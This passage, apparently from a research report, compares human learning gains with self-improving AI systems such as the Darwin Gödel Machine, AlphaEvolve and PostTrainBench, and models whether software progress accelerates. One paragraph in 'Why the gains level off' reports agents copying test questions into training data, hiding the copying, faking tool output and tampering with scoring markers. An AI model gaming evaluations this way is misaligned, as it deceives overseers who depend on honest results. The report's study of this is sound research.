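For an AI that improves itself, it matters most whether learning makes the learner faster at learning, because only then would one gain help produce the next. *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?* (2017) has some evidence on this from 196,388 subscribers to an online brain-training service. People with doctorates scored 0.8 standard deviations higher on its tests than people who hadn't finished high school, which is equivalent to 12 points on an IQ scale. But when 69,202 of the subscribers trained for 100 days, those with more education improved only slightly faster than the rest, gaining an extra 0.04 to 0.37 standard deviations depending on the comparison. Clever people choose more education, so even these differences may owe little to universities.

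### A century of rising scores

Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Researchers measure it by giving one test to successive generations, or by giving the same people an old test and a new one. Test publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition, so if scores have been rising, the same people score lower on the new edition than on the old one.

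Something narrower than general intelligence must account for much of the rise in IQ scores. At three points a decade, the average person a century earlier would score about 70 today, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability, yet people then ran businesses, argued in court and built railways. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2007), Flynn argued that modern life had taught people to classify things and to reason about hypothetical cases. A person in 1900 who was asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals.

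Test results suggest that different abilities rose by different amounts. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) reports gains of three to four points a decade in reasoning with unfamiliar material and two in acquired knowledge. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, followed 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, who took three editions of the same test between 1957 and 1999. If only *g* had risen, the parts of the test most closely related to *g* should have shown the biggest gains. Scores rose more than this predicts on puzzles and picture tasks, and less on verbal tasks. However, the ranking of verbal and non-verbal gains depended on whether the researchers compared editions or generations, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

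Denmark has one of the best long-term records of intelligence test scores, because nearly all its young men have taken the same test for military service since 1957. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (Hegelund, Teasdale and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1.56 million men.

| Decade of birth | Estimated change in average score |
|---|---|
| 1940s | +3.8 |
| 1950s | +2.5 |
| 1960s | +1.3 |
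| 1970s | +0.3 |
| 1980s | −0.6 |
| 1990s | −1.3 |

The decline looks smoother here than it was. Complete scores exist only for men born in 1940–1958 and 1987–2000, and Hegelund and colleagues drew a curve through the gap. Much of the fall in the last decade came in a single one-point drop, when the draft board replaced paper booklets with computers. But the board also exempted more men in recent years, mostly men likely to score badly, which could hide a real decline. The slowing before 1980 is better established, because earlier Danish studies with less complete data also found it.

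Average scores in Denmark had a correlation of 0.99 with years of schooling and 0.97 with height, but any two things that rise steadily for 40 years will correlate strongly. Typical schooling rose from 9 years for men born in 1940 to 11 for those born in 1980. If each extra year added two points, schooling would explain about four of the nine points that scores rose. Better food probably contributed too, as the men also grew five centimetres taller. To that extent, the Flynn effect is not purely a software gain, because good nutrition also makes children's brains healthier.

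Norway's IQ scores peaked with men born in 1975. Some people blamed the fall on less intelligent parents having more children. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) tested this explanation by comparing brothers, since a younger brother doesn't on average inherit worse genes than an older one. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, their 2018 paper, shows that the rise, the peak and the fall all appear within families. Something in the boys' surroundings must have changed, though the comparison can't identify what.

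*Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (2026) lists several possible reasons for the fall in scores: young people rely on digital tools for arithmetic, the vocabulary tests contain dated words, and people may have specialised in abilities that old tests don't measure. If these explanations are right, scores fell partly because the useful skills changed. Scores also haven't fallen everywhere. In 2012 Flynn told Scientific American, for its article *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?*, that American scores were still rising at the old rate, and *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* notes that some countries have gained seven or eight points a decade.

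### Reading

School teaches many things together, so it's useful to look at tools of thought one at a time. Reading is a good first example because, as Heyes pointed out, it is too recent for genes to have shaped it.

In 2010 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues scanned the brains of 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten couldn't read, 22 had learned as adults, and 31 had learned as children. When the readers saw text, an area on the underside of the left side of the brain responded strongly, and the response was stronger in better readers. Written sentences also activated nearly all of the network that handles speech. People who had learned as adults showed most of the same changes. Reading took over some brain tissue that already had a use, and the area that responded to text responded slightly less to faces in people who could read.

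Learning to read also changes how people hear speech. In 1979, José Morais and colleagues asked Portuguese adults to add or remove the first sound of a made-up word. People who had never learned to read got about 20% of the answers right, while people from similar backgrounds who had learned as adults got about 70%. The illiterate adults spoke well, but they hadn't learned to treat a word as a sequence of separate sounds, as people do when they learn to read an alphabet.

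It is harder to tell whether literacy improves reasoning more generally, because most people learn to read at school. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied an exception, the Vai people of Liberia, who have their own script and learn it from friends and relatives. *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) reported that Vai readers without schooling were better than non-readers at tasks resembling what they did with the script, such as putting syllables together to make a sentence, but no better on most tests of logic and classification. Schooling made people better at explaining their reasoning, which suggests that some of the benefits attributed to literacy come from schooling.

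### Number words and the mental abacus

The Pirahã, a people of a few hundred in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In 2008, Michael Frank and colleagues asked Pirahã speakers to describe a group of ten objects as a researcher took objects away. Some speakers used the word that earlier researchers had translated as "one" for as many as six objects.

Frank and his colleagues then set out a row of spools of thread and asked 14 Pirahã adults to lay out the same number of balloons. The adults did this almost perfectly when the spools stayed in view, but when the researcher hid the spools first or dropped them one by one into a can, they made more mistakes as the number grew. Peter Gordon had found in 2004 that Pirahã adults made errors above about three even with the objects in view, so his method may have caused some of those errors. In both studies, people without number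 words had trouble keeping an exact number in mind.

The Pirahã also have little use for exact numbers in daily life, and this, rather than their language, could explain the result. In 2011, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues addressed this objection by testing four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language but had jobs, handled money and lived among people who count. These adults held up fingers to show quantities, but above three they were often wrong by one or two.

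So a short list of number words and a rule for using them give people an ability they otherwise lack, with the same brain. This is a large gain from a small piece of software, because bookkeeping, measurement and most of mathematics depend on that ability.

Children learning the mental abacus first add by moving beads on a real abacus, then by imagining the beads. Experts can add long columns of figures faster than most people can type them. David Barner and colleagues ran a three-year trial of the method with 204 children at a school in India, published in 2016. The trial randomly assigned some children to extra lessons in the mental abacus and the others to the same amount of extra ordinary mathematics. The abacus group became better at arithmetic, but their memory and reasoning improved no more than the other group's. Children who already had good memory for positions and shapes benefited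 most.

### Growing up without a language

Language would be the largest piece of learned software to remove, but no one could run that experiment deliberately. Something close to it happens to deaf children whose hearing families don't sign. Many have loving parents, enough food and an ordinary home, but can't take in the language around them.

In a 2002 study, Rachel Mayberry and colleagues compared deaf adults who had started learning American Sign Language at school age. Those who had heard and spoken English before losing their hearing learned to sign well. Those who had little language of any kind in early childhood still had trouble with grammar after decades of signing. Learning a first language therefore does improve a person's ability to learn another one later, but it has to happen during the first few years.

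Other effects can come in adulthood. When schools for deaf children opened in Nicaragua in the 1970s and 1980s, the pupils created a new sign language, which younger pupils made richer. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested two generations of signers with stories about a character who doesn't know that something has changed. The older generation, by then adults, had few signs for thinking and knowing, and often failed to predict what the character would do. Two years later they had learned more of these signs and did much better. The groups were small, but this is an example of adults gaining a way of understanding people from a few new words.

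The feral children whom Chollet cites are a worse test, because they lacked care as well as language. The best-documented modern case is a Californian girl whom researchers called Genie. Her father kept her tied up in a bedroom, with hardly anyone speaking to her, until she was 13. She later learned many words but little grammar. Genie had also been beaten and starved, and some doctors suspected a disability from birth, so nobody can tell which of these caused her difficulties.

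Neglect alone does a great deal of harm. In Bucharest, researchers randomly assigned half of 136 young children in orphanages to foster families. Charles Nelson and colleagues reported in 2007 that, at four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of 81 and the others 73. Both groups had grown up around people who spoke Romanian. Because children like Genie were neglected as well as cut off from language, we can't use their cases to measure how much of human intelligence comes from culture. Deaf children of caring families are much better evidence.

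### Where training stops helping

Almost all these gains are limited to tasks close to the ones people practised. The clearest example is a student who trained to remember lists of digits in the late 1970s. After more than 200 hours, he could repeat about 80 digits, up from seven. K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported in 1980 that the student, a keen runner, did this by turning groups of digits into running times. When the researchers gave him letters, he could remember about six. He had learned a way to store digits, but had not increased the capacity of his short-term memory.

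Companies have sold brain-training games by promising that practice will help with everything else. Adrian Owen and colleagues tested this in 2010 with 11,430 volunteers, who trained online for six weeks. The volunteers got better at the games they played but not at other tests, even closely related ones. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues reviewed programs that train working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Compared with people who spent the same time on some other activity, trainees showed no convincing improvement in reasoning or schoolwork.

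Gains from early teaching also tend to fade. In the Perry Preschool project, which began in Michigan in 1962, researchers randomly chose which of 123 poor children would attend a good nursery school. The children who attended were soon more than ten IQ points ahead, but lost that lead within a few years of starting ordinary school. They still earned more as adults and were less likely to be arrested, so they had kept something useful that the IQ tests didn't measure. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that gains from extra years of ordinary schooling last longer because the schooling leads to more demanding jobs, which keep the skills in use.

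Giving people equal schooling doesn't make their test scores equal, either. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11, using the birthday cut-off. They also had data on each family's social position and a rough genetic score based on variants associated with test performance. Two years of school made a bigger difference than either, but raised scores by about the same amount whatever a child's background or genes, so the gaps between the children stayed the same.

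In Denmark's long record, by contrast, the spread of scores shrank by about a fifth between men born in 1940 and those born in 1980. Weak pupils may have had more to gain when schools and diets were improving than when every child already attended a modern school. In both countries, large differences remained between people with the same number of years of schooling.

### Hanson's argument from steady gains

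The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge expected an intelligence explosion like the one Good described. Robin Hanson drew on schooling and the Flynn effect in his reply, published in the collection *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998). He argued that people already get cleverer by learning, and even learn how to learn, without any such explosion. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so later years add less to what a student can produce. Factory workers also improve more slowly over time, following a power law. If a worker gets 20% faster with each doubling of experience, the second month brings as much improvement as the whole second year.

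He made the same point about whole societies. IQ scores had risen for a century as people found better ways to think and teach, but the rise had been steady. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the chips became harder to design. In *Re: Intelligence increase*, a 2000 mailing-list message, Hanson offered the Flynn effect as data on how hard it is to raise intelligence, in a debate that had little other data.

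Later evidence supports diminishing returns even more strongly than Hanson's account did. The Danish gains shrank decade by decade before they stopped. Results from brain training and preschool also suggest that easy improvements are limited and often confined to particular skills.

But IQ scores are a poor way to detect acceleration. A score ranks a person against others, so the step from 100 to 110 needn't represent the same increase in ability as the step from 110 to 120. Scores could rise steadily while ability grows at a slowing or an accelerating rate.

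Slow feedback would also be hard to spot. Tomasik compares two equations for the growth of intelligence, I:

dI/dt = c (constant outside effort)

dI/dt = k × I (the improving system does the work)

The second gives exponential growth, but if k is small, the growth looks like a straight line for a long time. Suppose, for illustration, that IQ measured an absolute quantity and started at 100. If it grew by 0.3% a year, it would reach 135 after a century. If it rose by a constant 0.3 points a year, it would reach 130. A century of imperfect tests couldn't reliably distinguish exponential growth from linear growth.

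There is also little reason to expect much feedback in the human case. Pupils who score higher don't redesign their own brains. They might become better teachers or parents, but the next pupils benefit only some 25 years later, which allows about four rounds per century. The steady rise is therefore good evidence that an outside effort to educate people has diminishing returns, but weak evidence about a system that can use each improvement within months.

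Hanson's example of the engineers is more relevant because they used each generation of computers to design the next. Progress still didn't accelerate, but a process can produce enormous gains without accelerating. Moore's law was itself exponential, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years.

### What a student can't do

A student can learn to take notes, plan revision and check an answer, but can't change the rule by which a synapse gets stronger or weaker. All the gains from schooling came with that rule unchanged. AI developers change the equivalent rule in their systems whenever they find a better one. Educators have never tried anything like this, so we can learn little from the history of schooling about how much changing the rule could add.

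Teaching also takes a lot of time, and it has to be repeated for each person. Twelve years of school take each child roughly 12,000 hours of lessons. A friend of the student who learned to remember 80 digits would need long practice to learn his method. An AI developer can avoid this repetition by copying a trained model's weights.

Better inference efficiency can also make an AI think faster about everything, whereas practice with a mental abacus makes a child faster at sums without making the child's neurons fire faster. Gains from speed and copying don't require the kind of broad transfer that brain training failed to produce.

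In one way, the comparison with students makes self-improvement look too easy for AI. A pupil can learn calculus in a year because Newton and Leibniz already worked it out and the teacher knows which exercises will help. An AI trying to build a better learner than anyone has built before has nobody to copy, like Tomasik's market leader. Being able to change its learning rule will help only if it can find a change that works.

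## What programs that rewrite their own code have achieved

The surest way for a program to avoid a bad change to its own code is to prove beforehand that the change will help. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine around this idea. It could rewrite all of its own software, including the part that looks for proofs. Nobody has made a practical one, and the programs that now rewrite themselves rely on tests instead.

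### Proof before every change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, begins with a program that has two parts. One works on the machine's task and can be an ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for a possible rewrite together with a proof that it is worth making. The proofs start from axioms, statements the machine takes as given, which describe its hardware, its starting code, its surroundings and the reward it should maximise. The machine changes its code only after proving that:

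expected reward if it makes the rewrite now > expected reward if it leaves the code alone

A Gödel machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching for rewrites, so the value of leaving the code alone accounts for every better rewrite the machine might find later. If its axioms are true, the machine will never make a small improvement that prevents a bigger one.

Some improvements are easy to prove worthwhile, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine when the change itself takes almost no time. But Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so the machine has to pass up some useful rewrites. Schmidhuber accepts this limit and says that humans couldn't do much in such cases either.

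Search time is a more practical problem. The machine's first search method tries many proof-finding programs and gives longer ones a much smaller share of the time. Suppose the programming language has 10 instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long. The search can then take about 10²⁰ times as long as running that program, so if the program needs one second, finding it could take more than 200 times the age of the universe.

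The axioms are an even bigger obstacle for today's AI. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, changing and running programs. A new tool for running tests might help the agent or confuse it, depending on the model's training. Nobody knows how to write axioms that would settle the question, but a researcher can add the tool and count how many problems the agent solves.

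### An archive of agents that edit themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine does this automatically. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) dates the first feasible versions of Schmidhuber's idea to the arrival of powerful language-model agents, and this is the best known of them. It starts with one simple agent, written in the programming language Python and powered by a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then repeats five steps:

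1. It chooses a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains only the starting agent.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to a longer test.
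5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to:

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. An agent that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to choose it. This keeps the search from spending all its time on one early success.

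After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in published software, up from 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file and replace a short piece of text rather than overwrite the whole file. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best.

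Programmers had already made these useful inventions. OpenHands, an agent that people designed for the same Claude model, solved 51% of the same sample. Anthropic had reported 49% on the full set in October 2024, using a short prompt and two tools much like those the Darwin Gödel Machine started with. So most of the large gain came from repairing weak starting code, and it brought the system roughly to the level people had already reached.

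### How much the self-editing mattered

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts of it removed.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: each new agent replaces the last | 23.0% | 14.0% |

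The fourth row is the most important for self-improvement. In that version, the agents still improve, but a fixed editor, rather than the agents themselves, makes each new one. That version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Trial and error by a fixed editor therefore accounts for most of the gain, and letting better agents do the editing added about 11 points. Better editors also broke the code less often, as 51% of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 33% with the fixed editor.

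The archive mattered more. Without it, one bad edit could spoil everything that followed, and the system made almost no progress. However, the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and each of these two reduced versions cost about $10,000, so the full run's larger budget may explain some of the difference.

The best agent from the SWE-bench run also outperformed the starting agent when both used other models, which suggests that its edits did more than adapt it to one model's quirks. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks, while the starting agent solved only 19%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it solved 33%, compared with 23% for the starting agent. But the best agent from the Polyglot run, which had used o3-mini for its tests, scored only about one point higher than the starting agent with either Claude model. Both Claude models already scored more than 30% on Polyglot with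 the starting code, so the edits had probably fixed problems that mainly affected o3-mini.

### Agents that edit the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change the instructions for diagnosing failures, and people had written those instructions specifically for programming. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed this restriction in *Hyperagents* (2026). A hyperagent is one program that contains the code for doing a task and the code for improving agents, and it can edit both.

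On programming, this made little difference compared with the earlier system. The score on the full Polyglot set rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a similar gain. The benefit came in other fields. Accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing agent that people had designed. The zero is misleading, because the starting agent failed to give its answers in the required format. The score for writing a reward function to train a simulated four-legged robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of a standard reward.

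Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the hyperagents had become better at improving agents in general. They took hyperagents that had practised on papers and robots, froze their editing code, and gave it 50 attempts to build an agent for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The resulting agents reached 63% accuracy, while those built by the original editor in the same number of attempts scored zero. Moving only the editing code to the new task gave 62%, while moving only the task-solving code gave 10%. During its earlier practice, the editing code had acquired a record of past scores and a store of notes on what had worked.

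This is good evidence that a program can get better at improving programs. Some of the skills that carried over may have been simple, since the grading agents also scored zero at first because of their output format. The advantage also didn't last. When the researchers allowed 200 attempts and let the editor keep changing itself, hyperagents with earlier practice reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that could be chance. When the researchers started from an expert-written grader, accuracy on the full test rose only from 56.1% to 60.1%. Practice made the early gains much faster, but these results don't show that it raised the final level.

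Other successors change different parts of the cycle. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a potential parent by its descendants' performance as well as its own score. That makes sense because an agent can do well on the test without producing good descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task instead of between tests. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has the agents share what they learn, much as people do in Henrich's account of culture.

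### Code that trains and runs models

All these systems edit the code around a frozen model. Changes to the code that trains or runs models are closer to AI research, since they can make the next model cheaper or better.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs by repeatedly editing and testing them (Novikov et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an automatic scoring test. AlphaEvolve picks earlier versions from a database, a Gemini language model proposes edits to them, and the best-scoring results go back into the database. The system found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It also made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.

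Speeding up the calculation by 23% cut training time by only 1%, so the calculation must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. To keep gaining, a system has to improve many parts of the process. AlphaEvolve improved several, and it cut the work of speeding up one such calculation from months to days. But Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said they took months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

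In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released Autoresearch, a small public version of the same idea. An agent edits one file of code that trains a tiny language model. The computer trains the model for five minutes, and the agent keeps the edit if the model predicts text better. An online essay, *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that the agent tried about 700 edits and kept about 20. Together, the kept edits cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by 11%. They also worked on a model with twice as many layers. The essay describes the runs as overnight, but 700 five-minute runs would take one chip 58 hours.

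An 11% saving from a few days of unsupervised work on a leading expert's code is impressive, but it is small next to the roughly sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for the field. Reaching sixfold would take about 15 such rounds, each saving another 11%, and later rounds would probably save less. Ord lists Karpathy's experiments among the minor examples of AI partly automating AI research, which seems right for now. The result also doesn't improve the agent that did the work, because that agent runs on a much larger model.

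### Agents that train another model

An agent can also do the training itself. Developers turn a base model, which has had only pretraining, into a useful assistant through further training called post-training. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to post-train a small base model to do well on a given test. Each agent had internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, but no starting code or training data.

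In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. The agent found a set of 200,000 examples and wrote the training code, but its first job ran out of time after nearly six hours with 38% of the work done. It then reduced the set to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing file, and Gemma scored 29%. A final round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37%, up from zero at the start. The run cost $4.62, excluding the chip.

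The table gives average scores for the four base models in the study. The first column shows their scores with no post-training but with a few worked examples before each question.

| Test | Base model shown examples | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Developers' own version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
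| Graduate-level science | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Programming | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Health advice | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Weighted average | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

Opus 4.6 was the best agent in the study, but its lead over the first column comes almost entirely from function calling, where the answer has to follow an exact format. On the other six tests, ten hours of training worked about as well as, or worse than, showing the base model a few examples. Agents sometimes beat the developers on a single test. One trained Gemma to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version, but Google was training a model for general use, while the agent's model needed to do well on only one test.

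Agents have improved a lot since then. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average score of one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, from 4.5% to 36.5%. The developers' version scored 44.8%, so the agent achieved about four-fifths of their gain. Opus 4.6 had achieved about a third across all four models. GPT-5.6 Sol's version came close to the developers' on school mathematics, science and health advice, and scored well above it on function calling. It was still far behind on creative writing, with 14% to the developers' 49%.

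Agents can now do much of a standard post-training job on a small model, but the original study found little sign that they invent better ways to do it. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, the usual method of training on examples of good answers, and only the Claude agents sometimes added reinforcement learning. The agents spent their effort on choosing data and adjusting settings.

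The job also leaves the agent itself unchanged. Most attempts to raise scores on PostTrainBench have improved the code around the agent. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead generates large numbers of practice tasks, so that developers can train the agent's own model to do post-training. This brings the process nearer to an AI that trains its successor.

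### Why the gains level off

The simplest reason is that the model's weights are frozen. Better tools and instructions help a model use what it already knows, but they can't teach it much. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes SIA, a system that can change both the weights and the code around the model. On a task of classifying Chinese legal texts, SIA reached 50% by changing only the code and 70% by training the weights as well. Zhang and colleagues say the Darwin Gödel Machine is also limited by its frozen model, and they hope to extend it to rewrite its own training code.

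The code around a model can matter as much as the model. In *PostTrainBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 10 points more than the Chinese model Qwen3 Max when both used the same surrounding code. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 12 points more with OpenAI's code than with a general-purpose alternative. A system called HarnessX helped weak models most, but strong models can also gain. The company Poetiq used automatic editing of the surrounding code to raise Gemini 3.1 Pro from 78.6% to 90.9% on a hard programming test, which removed more than half of the model's failures.

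Noisy tests also slow progress. A language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so some agents score well by luck. Suppose 20 equally good agents each have a 50% chance of solving each of 50 tasks. The luckiest will typically solve about 32, and a system that selects agents by score will count this luck as improvement. Something like this happened to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full set, where its gain was nearly a third smaller.

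Smaller improvements take more attempts to detect. Reliably distinguishing an agent that solves 50% of tasks from one that solves 60% takes about 200 attempts by each. Distinguishing 50% from 51% takes about 20,000. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench prices, the first test would cost $1,200 per agent and the second $120,000. Autoresearch largely avoids this problem because it measures how well a model predicts a long text, which varies much less from run to run than a count of solved tasks.

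Some edits raise the score without making the system more capable. Rank and colleagues' base models scored 8.5% on multiple-choice science questions when shown no examples. This was below the 25% expected from guessing because the models often answered in the wrong format. Teaching a model the format raises its score a lot without adding to its knowledge. Rank and colleagues expected agents to get from 7.5% to about 30% fairly easily in this way, and further gains to be much harder.

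Agents also cheat. An automatic check flagged Opus 4.6 for cheating in 12 of its 84 runs, more than any other agent. Opus 4.6 copied test questions into its training data and in one case changed the names of functions, apparently to hide the copying. Flagged runs got the base model's score, so the averages exclude the cheating that the check caught. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine at times faked the output of its tools and tampered with the markers used for scoring. An AI that kept improving itself using a test it could cheat on would get steadily better at cheating, and its later versions might be worse at the real work.

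Most of these limits are specific to the experiments. Researchers froze the models because training a new one is expensive, and they could choose harder tests or run more of them. They also fixed the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents. In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents edit the rules for choosing parents, and they think the approach is feasible. The runs were also far smaller than an AI company could afford.

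Two limits apply to software in general. First, any program that changes itself has to find out whether the change helped, and proofs and tests both use computation that it could have used for something else. Smaller gains take more testing to detect. This is a matter of statistics, so it would affect a very intelligent AI too, though such an AI could choose better tests. The second limit matters less in practice. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) shows that if the outside resources stay fixed, an ordinary unchanging program could imitate the whole process of self-modification. Rewriting itself therefore can't let a program solve problems that no other program with the same resources could solve, though it can make the program vastly faster at solving the rest.

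### Evolution with cheaper trials

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the hyperagents and AlphaEvolve all use evolution's basic method of varying a population and selecting from it. They can also produce and test a new variant with far fewer resources than were needed for evolution to produce and test a new kind of ape.

A five-minute autoresearch run on a chip that draws 700 watts uses about 0.06 kilowatt-hours, not counting the model that suggests the edit. Renting the chip for the run costs about 25 cents at the prices in *PostTrainBench*. In human evolution, a trial was one life. A person uses about 100 watts, so a 25-year generation takes around 20,000 kilowatt-hours of food. That generation uses over 300,000 times as much energy as the autoresearch run and lasts more than two million times as long. The Darwin Gödel Machine's trials are much more expensive than autoresearch's, at about $275 per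 agent, but each takes only hours.

A bacterium can copy itself using about a billionth of a joule, over a hundred trillion times less than the autoresearch run used. Most of the organisms in the estimate that Yudkowsky cites must have been microbes, which is why no AI could match the total. Far fewer hominids have lived. If a few hundred thousand were alive at any time, perhaps 60 billion lived during the 5 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*. A company with 100,000 chips could do that many five-minute runs in about six years.

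A program that rewrites its own code shouldn't need nearly as many trials as evolution did, because each trial is better informed. Mutations are random, and most of the helpful ones disappear by chance. A language model reads the record of what went wrong and suggests a repair, and an archive keeps every success that the tests detect. Autoresearch kept about 3% of its edits, which would be an extraordinary rate for mutations.

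But a hominid's life tested a complete brain over many years of experience, while a five-minute run tests a very small model on one measure. Such short trials are useful only for finding changes that also work at full size. Autoresearch's changes still worked when the model was twice as deep, but today's leading models are thousands of times larger than that. Finding changes that help only at that size would still require full training runs.

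## Whether software gains speed up the next software gains

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, better agents were somewhat better editors, but people still chose the tasks, trained the underlying model and paid for each run. If AI did all the research at an AI company, every gain in software would enlarge or improve the workforce looking for the next one. But the next gain would also be harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Economists have a standard equation for comparing these two effects.

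### A model in which research feeds itself

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain how new ideas make economies more productive. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results.

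The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can improve the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they add the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

In most fields, the amount of research labour depends on budgets and on how many people train for the work. Under full automation with fixed chips, it depends on the software. If an AI researcher needs half as much computation as before, the same chips can run twice as many, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E, with a constant c, gives:

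dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, with acceleration when r is above 1. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which is also above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but the two values can otherwise differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 in the usual sense and 1.1 in Ord's.

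The step from A to E is exact only for inference efficiency. Better training efficiency gives a developer a more capable model rather than more copies of the old one. For simplicity, Chan and colleagues assume that these capability gains raise the effective number of researchers in proportion to A, but they admit that this is questionable.

### Seventeen months or nine years

Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which are averages from three fields of AI. The difference is 0.39, so each time the software doubles in quality, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes only 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does for training efficiency today, nine doublings take:

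4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

If r is 0.7 and β is still 1.01, then λ is about 0.71, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, and nine doublings take about nine years.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
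| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 10 months |
| Ninth doubling | 16 days | 4.5 months | 2 years |
| All nine | 17 months | 3.4 years | 9 years |

Nine doublings multiply software quality by 512 in every column. That is one doubling short of the thousandfold gain that Davidson and colleagues equate with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. So software could bring large gains even if r is below 1.

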